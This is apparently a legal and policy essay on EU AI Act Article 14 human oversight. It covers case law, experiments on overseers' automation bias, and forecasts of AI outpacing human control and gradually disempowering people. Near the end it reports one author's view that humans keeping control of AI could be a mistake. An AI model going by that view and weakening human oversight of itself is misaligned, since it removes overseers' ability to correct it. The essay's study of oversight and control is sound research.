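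Article 10 also imposes duties concerning the system as a whole. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination at work, the platform must take steps, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. The people overseeing the system must have the authority to override its decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The AI Act has no equivalent protection against dismissal or discipline, which would matter a great deal to the supermarket's recruiter.

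National judges have developed their own rules. In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that allowed more administrative decisions to be fully automated (2018-765 DC). It accepted the law, but held that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The authority must understand the program and its changes well enough to explain in detail to the person concerned how the program reached the result. The Council thus allowed fully automated decisions as long as people control the algorithm's rules.

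In Italy, the leading cases came from teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to schools far from home, sometimes despite their high rankings. In rulings from 2019 and 2020, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, required that the authority be able to explain the algorithm, that the algorithm not discriminate, and that it not be the only decision-maker. The last requirement, which the judges called "non-exclusivity", means that a person must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it. The Council of State described this as a principle of European law, which is about as close as any senior court has come to the general requirement of human control that supporters want. However, the court relied largely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

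The Spanish "reserve of humanity" is mostly the work of legal scholars, notably Juli Ponce Solé. They argue that some public decisions should be reserved for people, above all discretionary ones, where the official has to weigh interests and may need empathy. Under this doctrine, software could calculate a pension but could not decide whether a family's circumstances justify an exception. Spain's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights (2021) adopts the idea but lets legislators depart from it if they provide suitable safeguards.

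These rules all give some protection against a decision that no person has examined or can examine. The passenger data ruling, the French decision and the Platform Work Directive also require people to keep some control over the system that produces the decisions. But that control is mainly meant to give the individual a fair result that can be explained, and each of the three applies to one police unit, authority or platform at a time. None of the rules gives anyone a power over AI in general.

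### The best case for recognition

A lawyer who wanted the Court to recognize a principle would do best to propose a narrow one, perhaps that nobody has to accept a seriously harmful decision by a public authority unless a person can examine and change it. The Sofia court's question about a "right to human oversight of important decisions" might give the Court an opportunity to recognize such a principle, if it finds the question admissible.

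This principle would also have legal support outside Article 14. France's 1978 data protection law prohibited administrative and private decisions based solely on an automated profile of someone's personality. It also barred judges from relying on such a profile to assess a person's behavior. The EU adopted a similar rule in the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. Outside EU legislation, the Council of Europe's modernized data protection convention of 2018 gives people a right to have their views considered before a purely automated decision significantly affects them. This is arguably more specific national and international support than the Court had for the principle against age discrimination in Mangold.

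National traditions do not all agree, though. German administrative law has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017 if a law permits them and the authority has no discretion. Sweden's administrative procedure act simply lists automated decisions among the ways an authority may decide. Some of the apparent agreement is also circular. When an Italian court relies on the GDPR, its ruling is more evidence of the spread of EU legislation than of an independent Italian tradition. A claim that member states share a rule against automating discretionary decisions would be easier to defend than a claim about all decisions.

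Constitutional rank is harder to show, because neither the Treaties nor the Charter mentions human control. Supporters could argue that human dignity requires it. A safer argument is that human review is part of rights that already have constitutional rank, such as the right to be heard and the right to an effective remedy. If only a program receives an applicant's objections, and it cannot depart from its rules, it is doubtful that anyone has heard the applicant. The Court would probably prefer this argument, because it could accept it without recognizing a new principle.

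The exceptions in the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, which both allow some automated decisions, are a smaller obstacle to a general principle than they seem. An opponent could say that a rule with so many exceptions is not a general principle, but the directive in Mangold also let states treat people differently by age for good reasons, and the Court asked whether the German rule was proportionate. Judges could similarly ask whether an authority had good enough reasons to refuse a visa without human involvement.

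Article 14 is a poor fit for the requirement of generality. It applies only to high-risk systems, which, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Commission once estimated at 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. Legislators chose the covered uses one by one, much as they chose the situations in which companies must treat shareholders equally.

It also fails the requirement that a general principle work without detailed legislation. A judge could apply the narrow principle to a visa refusal by asking whether an official was able to look at the case and change the result, but could not work out from first principles which interface tools a software company must build, what belongs in its instructions, or how to divide the work between provider and deployer. These are choices for legislators. In light of NCC Construction, Article 14 probably reflects some constitutional values but gets its content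 from the AI Act.

Courts might still derive a modest principle of system-level control for public authorities. If an agency has to give reasons for its decisions, it arguably has to understand the software behind them and notice when that software changes. The French ruling and the passenger data case both support this argument. Courts have less basis for applying the principle to private companies, since a supermarket, unlike a ministry, generally does not have to give rejected applicants reasons for its decision.

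Courts could therefore plausibly recognise a requirement of human control over individual decisions, at least serious ones made by public authorities. This would benefit the people affected. But Article 14 would be only one piece of supporting evidence, and a fairly weak one, because it gives those people no right to human review.

### Why it probably fails for AI as a whole

People who worry about AI displacing humanity want a principle of collective control, but the case law offers very little support for one. The Court would have no specific rule to treat as an expression of that principle, because the existing rules protect individuals or concern one organization's system. The legislators' decision to drop Parliament's Article 4a would also count against it, since even that clause applied only system by system.

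The EU's limited powers are another obstacle, because the EU can act only where the member states have given it authority, and a general principle does not enlarge that authority. National security remains each state's responsibility, so much of the AI that a collective rule would have to cover is outside the EU's authority.

A court would also struggle to decide what to order. Suppose a citizen claimed that Europe's banks, hospitals and ministries had become so dependent on a few AI models that no parliament could realistically switch them off. The citizen would first need standing, and the EU courts rarely let individuals challenge general measures that affect everyone alike. If the judges did hear the case, they would have to decide how much dependence is too much, which models to restrict and who should enforce the restriction, which is why a general principle of human control needs legislation.

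Two existing doctrines might partly support a general principle of human control. One is precaution, which Artegodan extended to public safety in general. If there is credible evidence that some AI could escape human control and hurt people, precaution helps to justify a law against it and makes that law harder for affected companies to overturn. It is much less useful for forcing legislators to act, because judges leave them wide discretion over which risks to accept and how to respond to the rest.

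The other is a rule from Meroni, a 1958 case about scrap metal. The governing body of the European Coal and Steel Community had handed financial decisions to outside bodies in Brussels. The Court held that the governing body could not delegate broad discretion, because doing so would replace its choices with theirs and shift responsibility to them. The Court has since relaxed the rule for EU agencies, but the reasoning applies well to machines. If the Commission let an AI system set competition policy, a court might well find that the Commission had given away a power it had to exercise itself.

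This would protect public institutions' ability to make their own decisions, which is one part of collective control. It would not stop private companies from handing over their decisions, and an economy can become impossible to steer even if no institution formally delegates anything.

### Analogy as another route

A litigant who cannot establish a general principle may instead ask a judge to apply Article 14 by analogy to a system that the Act does not list as high-risk. The advantage is that the judge would only have to find that the system is similar to those listed and that legislators left it out by mistake, without having to recognize a principle of constitutional rank.

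EU courts are cautious about extending a rule beyond its terms. In Krohn (1985), the Court of Justice held that a regulation normally applies only to the situations it describes. A trader could rely on an analogy if the rules that applied to it were very similar to the ones it wanted, and if they contained an omission that was incompatible with a general principle of EU law. This test is nearly circular for Article 14, because a litigant who turned to analogy for lack of a general principle would still need one. An established principle such as equal treatment might be enough, if the litigant could show that the Act treats two equally dangerous systems differently for no good reason.

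The wording of a law can also rule out an analogy. In Daily Mail (1988), reproduced in RGSL's *European Company Law* (2008), a British company wanted to move its central management to the Netherlands, mainly to avoid tax on a sale of assets. It relied partly on a directive about the free movement of people, but the Court held that the directive concerned only natural persons and that its provisions could not "by their nature" apply to companies by analogy.

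The Court went further in Sturgeon (2009), a case about airline passengers. An EU regulation required airlines to compensate passengers for cancelled flights, but did not clearly require it for late ones. The judges extended the compensation to passengers who arrive at least three hours late, because they lose as much time as passengers whose flights are cancelled. They relied on equal treatment and on a recital that mentioned long delays alongside cancellations. So a court can impose costs on private companies even when the articles of a law do not spell them out. Someone who wanted to extend Article 14 could cite recital 27 in the same way, but legislators described the principles in that recital as non-binding.

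It is difficult to find a gap in the AI Act for a court to fill. Annex III is a closed list of high-risk uses, and Article 7 lets the Commission add to it under set conditions, including that the new use is at least as risky as those already there. Legislators also considered systems that are not high-risk, since Article 95 encourages voluntary codes for them. A judge who added an AI companion app to the list because it manipulates lonely people, for example, would be doing the Commission's job without following the required procedure.

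The Act's fines are a further difficulty, because EU law requires a clear and unambiguous legal basis for any penalty, even a non-criminal one. The maker of the companion app could look up Annex III, see that its product is not there, and reasonably conclude that it does not have to provide a stop button. A court could hardly approve a fine if the company had to guess that its app was similar enough to the listed systems to be covered.

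An analogy to Article 14 is more promising in cases that don't involve a fine. Suppose a company uses AI to manage a private swimming pool, the system falls outside the high-risk list, and a swimmer is injured because no employee could switch off a faulty pump. If the swimmer claims compensation, the judge must decide whether the company took reasonable care. The judge could look at Article 14 to see what EU legislators expect of people who run risky AI, and conclude that a careful company would have had an off switch. The judge would be applying the ordinary law of negligence, and another judge could reasonably disagree.

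## How well human oversight works, and what failure means for a general rule

Anyone who wants to extend Article 14 to more AI is relying on overseers to notice when a system goes wrong and do something useful about it. Researchers have tested this for years, mostly by giving people a machine's advice and measuring whether they improve on it. The results are mixed, and for some uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring, they are fairly poor.

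### The first experiments and Green's critique

Ben Green and Yiling Chen published one of the best-known early tests, *Disparate Interactions*, in 2019. They recruited several hundred people online, described criminal defendants to them, and asked how likely each defendant was to miss their trial or be arrested before it. Some participants also saw the prediction of a risk-assessment algorithm like those some American judges consult.

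These participants predicted better than the ones without the algorithm but worse than the algorithm alone, so on average their changes to its predictions made them less accurate. They were also bad at judging how accurate they or the algorithm had been, and seeing the algorithm's predictions led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias. But the participants were not judges and knew only a few facts about each defendant, so it is hard to say what an experienced judge with a full file would do.

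Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In Green's view, the policies then do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid blame for the results by pointing to the official who supervises it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's complaint that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" about people's ability to oversee algorithms.

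Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and get public approval for both.

### When people make a good system worse

The largest body of evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall against the better of the two was fairly small, about 0.23 standard deviations.

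The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results about 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
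| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at recognizing birds can probably also tell when the AI has misidentified one, but someone who spots fake reviews at little better than chance has no good way of knowing when to overrule a system that is right 73% of the time.

The combinations also did relatively well at creating things, such as text, but showed losses on decisions. This is a concern for Article 14 because most of the uses in Annex III involve decisions about people. The combined result can still improve as the AI does, even if it remains worse than the AI alone, so Wilson and colleagues go a little too far when they infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. But AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel review task than the bird task.

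There are two reasons not to apply these numbers directly to Article 14. In most of the experiments, a person received advice and gave the final answer, whereas an Article 14 overseer may also watch a system over time and stop it. The experiments also generally counted all errors equally, but preventing one serious error can outweigh causing several minor ones, as in the earlier illustration.

### Recruiters and discriminatory advice

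Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human overseers counteract a discriminatory system. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), they ran an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the kind of people who would do this oversight in practice. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from a pool of applicants, with advice from a system that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory.

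The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whatever its bias, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. A fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study. So the system's design had some effect on who got the job or the loan, and the overseers did not make up for a bad design.

The EU Policy Lab (2024) earlier reported that the same professionals "largely ignored" the advice. This is compatible with the 55%, because someone who ignores a recommendation will often pick the recommended candidate anyway. If that is what happened, the professionals relied on both systems to the same modest extent, whether or not the system deserved it. That would not quite be automation bias, because they were not trusting the machine blindly, and a warning about relying too much on AI would not have helped them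 tell the two systems apart.

A team at the University of Washington found much more deference in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a résumé-screening experiment with 528 participants. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes the set-up. In each of four rounds, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signaled their race. Participants had no AI in the first round, and in the others they saw AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

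Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one group, participants favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of their unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias by only about 13%.

The study's design probably explains part of the gap between 55% and 90%. If four candidates are equally good, following the AI doesn't lower the quality of the choice, and it is a convenient way to break the tie. But real recruiters face many near-ties, so this explanation is not very reassuring.

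Article 14 relies quite heavily on tools for interpreting a system's output. In 2024, Cecil and colleagues ran five hiring experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees to test whether explaining a system's advice helps. Incorrect advice made participants' decisions worse because they failed to dismiss it, and adding heatmaps or charts that explained the advice made little difference.

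The small number of cases may also have made the bias hard to notice. The supermarket's recruiter became suspicious only after making the same correction thirty times, and someone who sees three or four recommendations has very little evidence of a pattern.

### Where overseers help

The best evidence in favor of oversight comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a while, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody told the workers. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later compared the scores the workers had seen with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

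Unlike Green and Chen's participants, these workers had information that the score did not fully reflect, because they heard the caller's account and could look up a family's records. Similarly, a recruiter who has spoken to an applicant may be able to correct a ranking tool, while one who has only the CV that the tool read can offer only a second opinion on it.

People are bad at monitoring a system that is nearly always right. Gaube and colleagues note that people struggle to stay vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets may make this worse if they reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. High volume also makes oversight harder. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, or less than 15 seconds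 per answer.

Many participants tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline grades. Selective checking seems like a better use of 20 minutes, but these results don't show that it catches more errors, because there were only four groups of three and the results concern how the participants felt about the work.

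Oversight may also get harder the longer an organization relies on AI, because overseers who can no longer do a task themselves will have trouble noticing when the AI does it badly. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of colonoscopies at clinics in Poland. After the clinics began using AI to help find precancerous growths, the share of colonoscopies performed without AI in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

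Researchers have tested human oversight of single decisions far more than human control of whole systems. There is little experimental evidence on whether someone who reviews a month of results will notice a discriminatory pattern, or will press the stop button when a manager wants the work finished. This gap matters because Article 14 mostly requires control of the whole system. The experiments are strong evidence against relying on a person to approve each output, but weaker evidence about the rest of what the Article requires.

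### Who can reduce automation bias

Article 14 addresses these problems briefly, by requiring providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier rule of EU law that names a cognitive bias, and they think this one puts the duty largely on the wrong company, the provider.

Psychological research attributes automation bias to many factors, including tiredness, workload, training, the difficulty of the task, the social environment and whether anyone holds the overseer responsible for the result. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of these factors. For example, a company that sells recruitment software can put a warning beside every score, but it can't stop a supermarket from giving one recruiter 600 applications to finish by Friday.

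Laux and Ruschemeier suggest filling the gap through the deployer's duties in Article 26. They argue that because legislators thought automation bias important enough to mention in Article 14, the "necessary" training and support required by Article 26 should include measures against it. This reading is plausible, but a deployer could dispute it because Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

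According to Laux and Ruschemeier, there is also a considerable risk that providers will treat their own duty as a duty to notify and simply tell overseers that automation bias exists. They reject this interpretation because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not met the standard.

If a provider can be fined when overseers trust its system too much, it may also overcorrect and design the system to make them doubtful. The overseers would then reject good outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act mentions only overreliance and not the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, where people distrust an algorithm even after seeing that it is more accurate. They suggest that legislators may have preferred to tolerate human error as long as decision-making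 power does not shift to machines. This is weak evidence for human primacy, since legislators may equally have chosen the bias they had heard most about.

Proving a breach is harder still. One bad decision doesn't show that the overseer deferred to the machine, because people also make bad decisions unaided. Psychologists detect automation bias by running many trials, but repeating a real oversight process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the overseer's training and the log time stamps. If a recruiter approved 200 rankings in ten minutes, an expert could cite that as evidence of deference.

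To show that an overseer wrongly accepted an output, someone also has to know what the right output was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which the provider's fairness test requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test. Yet with one more woman the rates would be equal, and an employer might reasonably see no unfairness. EU discrimination law does not use the provider's threshold, and judges in these cases have tended to rely more on context than on statistics. If the provider, employer and court can disagree about whether the output was fair, it is difficult to prove that the overseer should have overridden it.

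### What would count as effective

Gaube and colleagues try to give "effective" a clearer meaning. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science center, and combines work from psychology, law, philosophy and computing. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which fits the aim in Article 14(2) well. By this standard, having a trained person with a stop button does not by itself prove that oversight is effective.

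They describe three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to be effective. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to recognize bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, where the person corrects the bad outputs and keeps the good ones, so that the person and the system together get better results than either could separately. The bird experiment reached synergy, but the hotel review experiment did not.

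An overseer can do any of this only if the relevant information reaches them and they notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. Like Baum and Laux, Gaube and colleagues want several layers of oversight, for single outputs, long-term patterns and legal compliance, although one person may fill more than one role.

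They turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying it to hiring showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. The same could happen with the two people who must confirm a biometric match under Article 14(5), although that rule requires each to verify it separately.

Where these conditions are missing, Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of control" in which companies may make the overseer a scapegoat for failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

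A related charge is "humanwashing", a term Wilson and colleagues use, by analogy with greenwashing, for describing a system as having a human in the loop to make it look good, without disclosing its drawbacks. They suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, the description is probably humanwashing. Humanwashing and misplaced blame often go together, since a company that has advertised its human reviewer can blame that person when things go wrong.

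The AI Act only partly protects the people who oversee AI systems from blame for errors they miss. Any fine goes to the provider or deployer, but an employer can still discipline a recruiter for missing an error that almost anyone would have missed.

### The risk of false assurance

One conclusion, which applies Green's argument more broadly, is that Article 14 would make a bad general rule. If overseers often fail, a law requiring human oversight of all AI would reassure the public without protecting it. Governments might then permit systems they would otherwise have banned or redesigned, because a human was supposedly in charge.

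A weak safeguard is still worth having unless it leads people to neglect other safeguards. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must meet the other requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and accuracy, even if its human overseer is useless.

That defense against the false-assurance objection is weaker for a general rule. Systems outside the high-risk class don't have to meet these other requirements, so if legislators extended Article 14 alone to them, the overseer would often be the main safeguard. The overseer would also have less information, because the logs and accuracy information that help people oversee high-risk systems come from other articles.

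What failure means for a general rule also depends on what the rule requires. A duty to have a person sign off every decision would face the problems found in the hiring experiments. A duty to make sure that someone can monitor and stop each system relies less on people's ability to make better decisions than the system in individual cases. A person who could never improve on a medical system's diagnoses might still notice that it had stopped working on images from a new scanner.

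### Overseeability as a condition of sale

The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. Read literally, Article 14(1) bars providers from selling a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee. On this reading, the failures in the experiments are grounds for keeping certain systems off the market rather than for rejecting the rule. That would make Article 14 a much stricter precedent than a duty to appoint a supervisor.

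The text of Article 14 supports this up to a point. Laux and Ruschemeier treat effectiveness as the legal standard. They are discussing automation bias, but the word "effectively" appears in paragraph 1 and governs the whole duty. If a provider tested its system with well-trained people who had plenty of time, and they missed nearly every serious error and could not tell when to stop the system, it is hard to see how the provider could claim compliance.

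Article 14(1) requires only that people "can" effectively oversee the system, so a system meets this requirement if suitable people could oversee it effectively in reasonable conditions. If a system's overseers keep failing, the provider can blame the deployer's staffing or training, sometimes correctly.

Whether a system complies also depends on how effective the oversight has to be. If handover is enough, almost any system with an off switch and an attentive user complies. If the law required synergy, the meta-analysis suggests that many systems would fail because they are better than people. The law would then ban some of the safest products, which legislators can hardly have wanted. The most sensible reading is that the law requires something close to error detection, with enough flexibility for fast systems, where people can only look for patterns of error afterwards. A provider could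 still argue under Article 8 that the state of the art allows no better oversight.

Enforcement will probably be less strict than the text, at least at first. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own conformity. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect checks to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. Such a check is easy to carry out, but a system can pass it even if no overseer has ever caught an error.

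An experiment that counts the errors overseers catch while monitoring the system would be much more informative than a checklist. But it takes expertise and money, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and someone would have to decide whether to repeat it after each update. Langer and colleagues favor combining checklists and experiments. They also warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", because a company can always explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best possible. If the final standard on human oversight is mostly a checklist, a company that follows it will benefit from the presumption of conformity, and in practice it will meet the oversight condition for selling its system by completing paperwork.

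A provider can also avoid the test by deciding that its system isn't high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the exemption in Article 6(3) relies on the provider's own assessment, and that its criteria don't address automation bias. A tool that only checks a decision a person has already made may qualify, even if people change their decisions whenever the tool disagrees.

Still, showing that nobody can oversee a system is in one respect easier than showing that a particular overseer was biased, because the tester can plant errors. In the "forced error" mode that Spain's AI agency recommends for training, the correct answer is known in advance, which removes much of the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. Planting errors works better for a wrong dose or a fake qualification than for fairness, where people may disagree about what counts as an error.

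Providers must include in their technical documentation an assessment of the oversight measures their system needs. An authority could ask what evidence supports that assessment instead of running the experiment itself. A provider that had never observed anyone trying to oversee its system would have little evidence to offer.

The condition of sale is therefore real, but for now its effect is mostly potential. It would keep a system off the market if people plainly could not oversee it, and it gives a determined authority a reason to demand tests. It is unlikely to stop a hiring tool whose overseers catch some errors but miss many others. Anyone using Article 14 as a precedent would do well to rely on this condition, because it makes the provider show that oversight is possible and doesn't assume that people are good at it. But they would have to add a requirement, which Green called for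 in 2022, that oversight be shown to work before anyone uses the system.

### The AI Security Institute's warning

All of these experiments involve systems that produce a score, a label or a recommendation. In late November 2026, the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham with concerns about much more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham cited the letter the next day when calling for an international agreement on human control.

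According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They believe AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". One reason is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which brings closer the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement.

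The institute also measures how long a cybersecurity task AI can complete on its own. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length was doubling every eight months, that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Longer tasks make oversight harder because the overseer has more steps to check and fewer natural points to intervene. If a system works alone for a day, its overseer may have to reconstruct the day's work to find out whether anything went wrong.

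The directors' warning is a forecast, and it concerns the techniques developers use to keep advanced models safe more than the overseers covered by Article 14. It becomes relevant to Article 14 when a company builds such a model into a high-risk system. The provider would then have to show that people can effectively oversee the system, while the government's own specialists see no reliable evidence that existing methods will be adequate for much stronger models. A strict reading of this condition of sale would keep some of these systems off the market until the evidence improves, while a loose reading would allow them with a stop button and a trained employee, who could neither do the system's work nor fully check it.

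## Human control over AI as a whole

If the experiments had come out better and every overseer in Europe reliably caught their system's mistakes, each company would control its own high-risk systems. People might still not control AI as a whole, just as a city full of careful drivers can still have traffic jams.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. The paper adds that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a recruiter can sense, decide and intervene in one employer's hiring even if nobody can do all three for hiring in general.

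### Five hundred employers, one ranking tool

Say that 500 employers use the same tool to rank job applicants, and each has a trained recruiter with an override and a stop button. Applicants normally have a 30% chance of reaching the shortlist. A flaw in the tool halves that chance for equally good applicants who learned their trade abroad. Each employer gets four such applicants a year.

At any one employer, a fair tool would shortlist about one of the four. A recruiter who sees all four rejected learns very little, because a fair tool would reject all four 24% of the time and the flawed one would do so 52% of the time.

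The 500 employers have 2,000 such applicants in total. A fair tool would shortlist about 600 of them, while the flawed tool shortlists about 300. Chance would rarely move the fair figure by more than about 40, so anyone who saw all the files together would spot the problem at once, but none of the 500 recruiters can see them all.

A good recruiter may still read the four CVs closely and rescue a candidate. If all 500 recruiters did so, the undiscovered flaw would do little harm. But that depends on recruiters noticing an error in a single file, which they often fail to do.

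Even when no recruiter makes a mistake and no individual file needs correcting, employers' use of the same score can make an applicant much more likely to be rejected everywhere. If someone applies to ten employers whose recruiters judge independently and shortlist 30% of applicants each, the chance of ten rejections is about 3%. If all ten employers use the same score and cut-off, one low score means ten rejections, and the chance rises to 70%. In practice the employers' needs and applicant pools differ, so the real figure would be lower.

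If one recruiter does become suspicious and presses the stop button, the tool keeps running at the other 499 employers. The recruiter probably doesn't know who they are, since private employers don't have to register their use of such a tool in the Act's database. The recruiter's employer also has to pay people to read CVs while its competitors do not, so it has a reason to switch the tool back on.

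### What the Act adds above the overseer

Other parts of the AI Act give the software company a wider view than the recruiter's. Its post-market monitoring system must collect and analyze data on the tool's performance for as long as customers use it. If the company gathers results from all 500 employers, it will find the 300 missing applicants. It must then correct the tool, and it can send the same correction to every customer.

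The weak point of this monitoring is its data, which the company has to get from deployers or find elsewhere. The Act does not clearly entitle the company to every customer's hiring results, and a company that would rather not know them can write a monitoring plan that collects little data.

A national authority can go further and order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the tool. To switch off all 500 copies, it would have to order a recall, which takes existing copies out of service, because withdrawal only keeps new copies off the market. The authority can also demand measures when the tool meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

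This is control by a public institution, so the Act does not leave everything to 500 isolated recruiters. But this control comes from the rules on market surveillance and would exist without Article 14. It also applies to one product at a time, so after a recall the employers can buy a rival tool the next day. The authority has no power to decide that too much hiring depends on software, or to make employers keep enough recruiters to manage without it.

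No single body supervises all AI under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a three-way split for the bans and transparency rules. The Commission's AI Office handles AI systems from companies that also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles the EU's own institutions, and national authorities handle the rest.

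### Losing influence without a malfunction

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

The argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer these institutions openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Another is that the institutions need people's work. About 60% of US GDP pays for labor, and a state that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to educate them and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily.

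If AI does most of the work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Companies that profit from AI can spend those profits lobbying for rules that favor more AI. Governments that tax AI profits need voters less, and can use AI to predict and prevent protests. AI also changes culture as it produces more of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes reinforce one another until people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

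Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can happen while each AI does exactly what its operator asked. This is a difficulty for Article 14 because overseers look for anomalies and bad outputs, and there may not be any.

The supermarket chain from the earlier example could hand more and more decisions to AI without breaking the law. It begins with the ranking tool, then lets AI plan shifts, choose suppliers, set prices and decide which stores to close. Hiring is a high-risk use, and so is shift planning if it relies on workers' behavior or personal traits. Those systems must have human overseers, but the others generally don't need them. Each step saves money, and after ten years the managers are approving plans that none of them could have written.

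Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that don't. A legal duty helps because it binds every competitor in the EU market. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory oversight of critical decisions among their proposed remedies, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly "stopgaps", which could still provide time to develop something better. The more a rule costs, the more a company gains by getting around it, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind countries that don't.

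### Would people let it happen?

This forecast is based on incentives, and much of it is open to dispute. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, points out that people would still own the companies and computers after wages disappeared, so the income from AI would go to human owners and governments could tax it. According to the notes, power is more likely to end up with a small group of owners and officials than to be lost by everyone. Their guess is that universal disempowerment by well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

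An owner's ability to stop an AI system does not ensure collective control. A few dozen executives and officials could keep firm control of AI while everyone else loses influence. AI would then be under human control, but not under the control of humanity as a whole.

Legal ownership also seems unlikely to keep its value. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. Shareholders and ministers might end up with similarly ceremonial powers. The comparison is imperfect because British kings knew they were losing power, much of it through war and revolution.

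In the same notes, the author questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, and thinks that refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake" if AI shares people's goals and is more competent than they are. The disagreement is partly about human primacy, which forecasts cannot settle.

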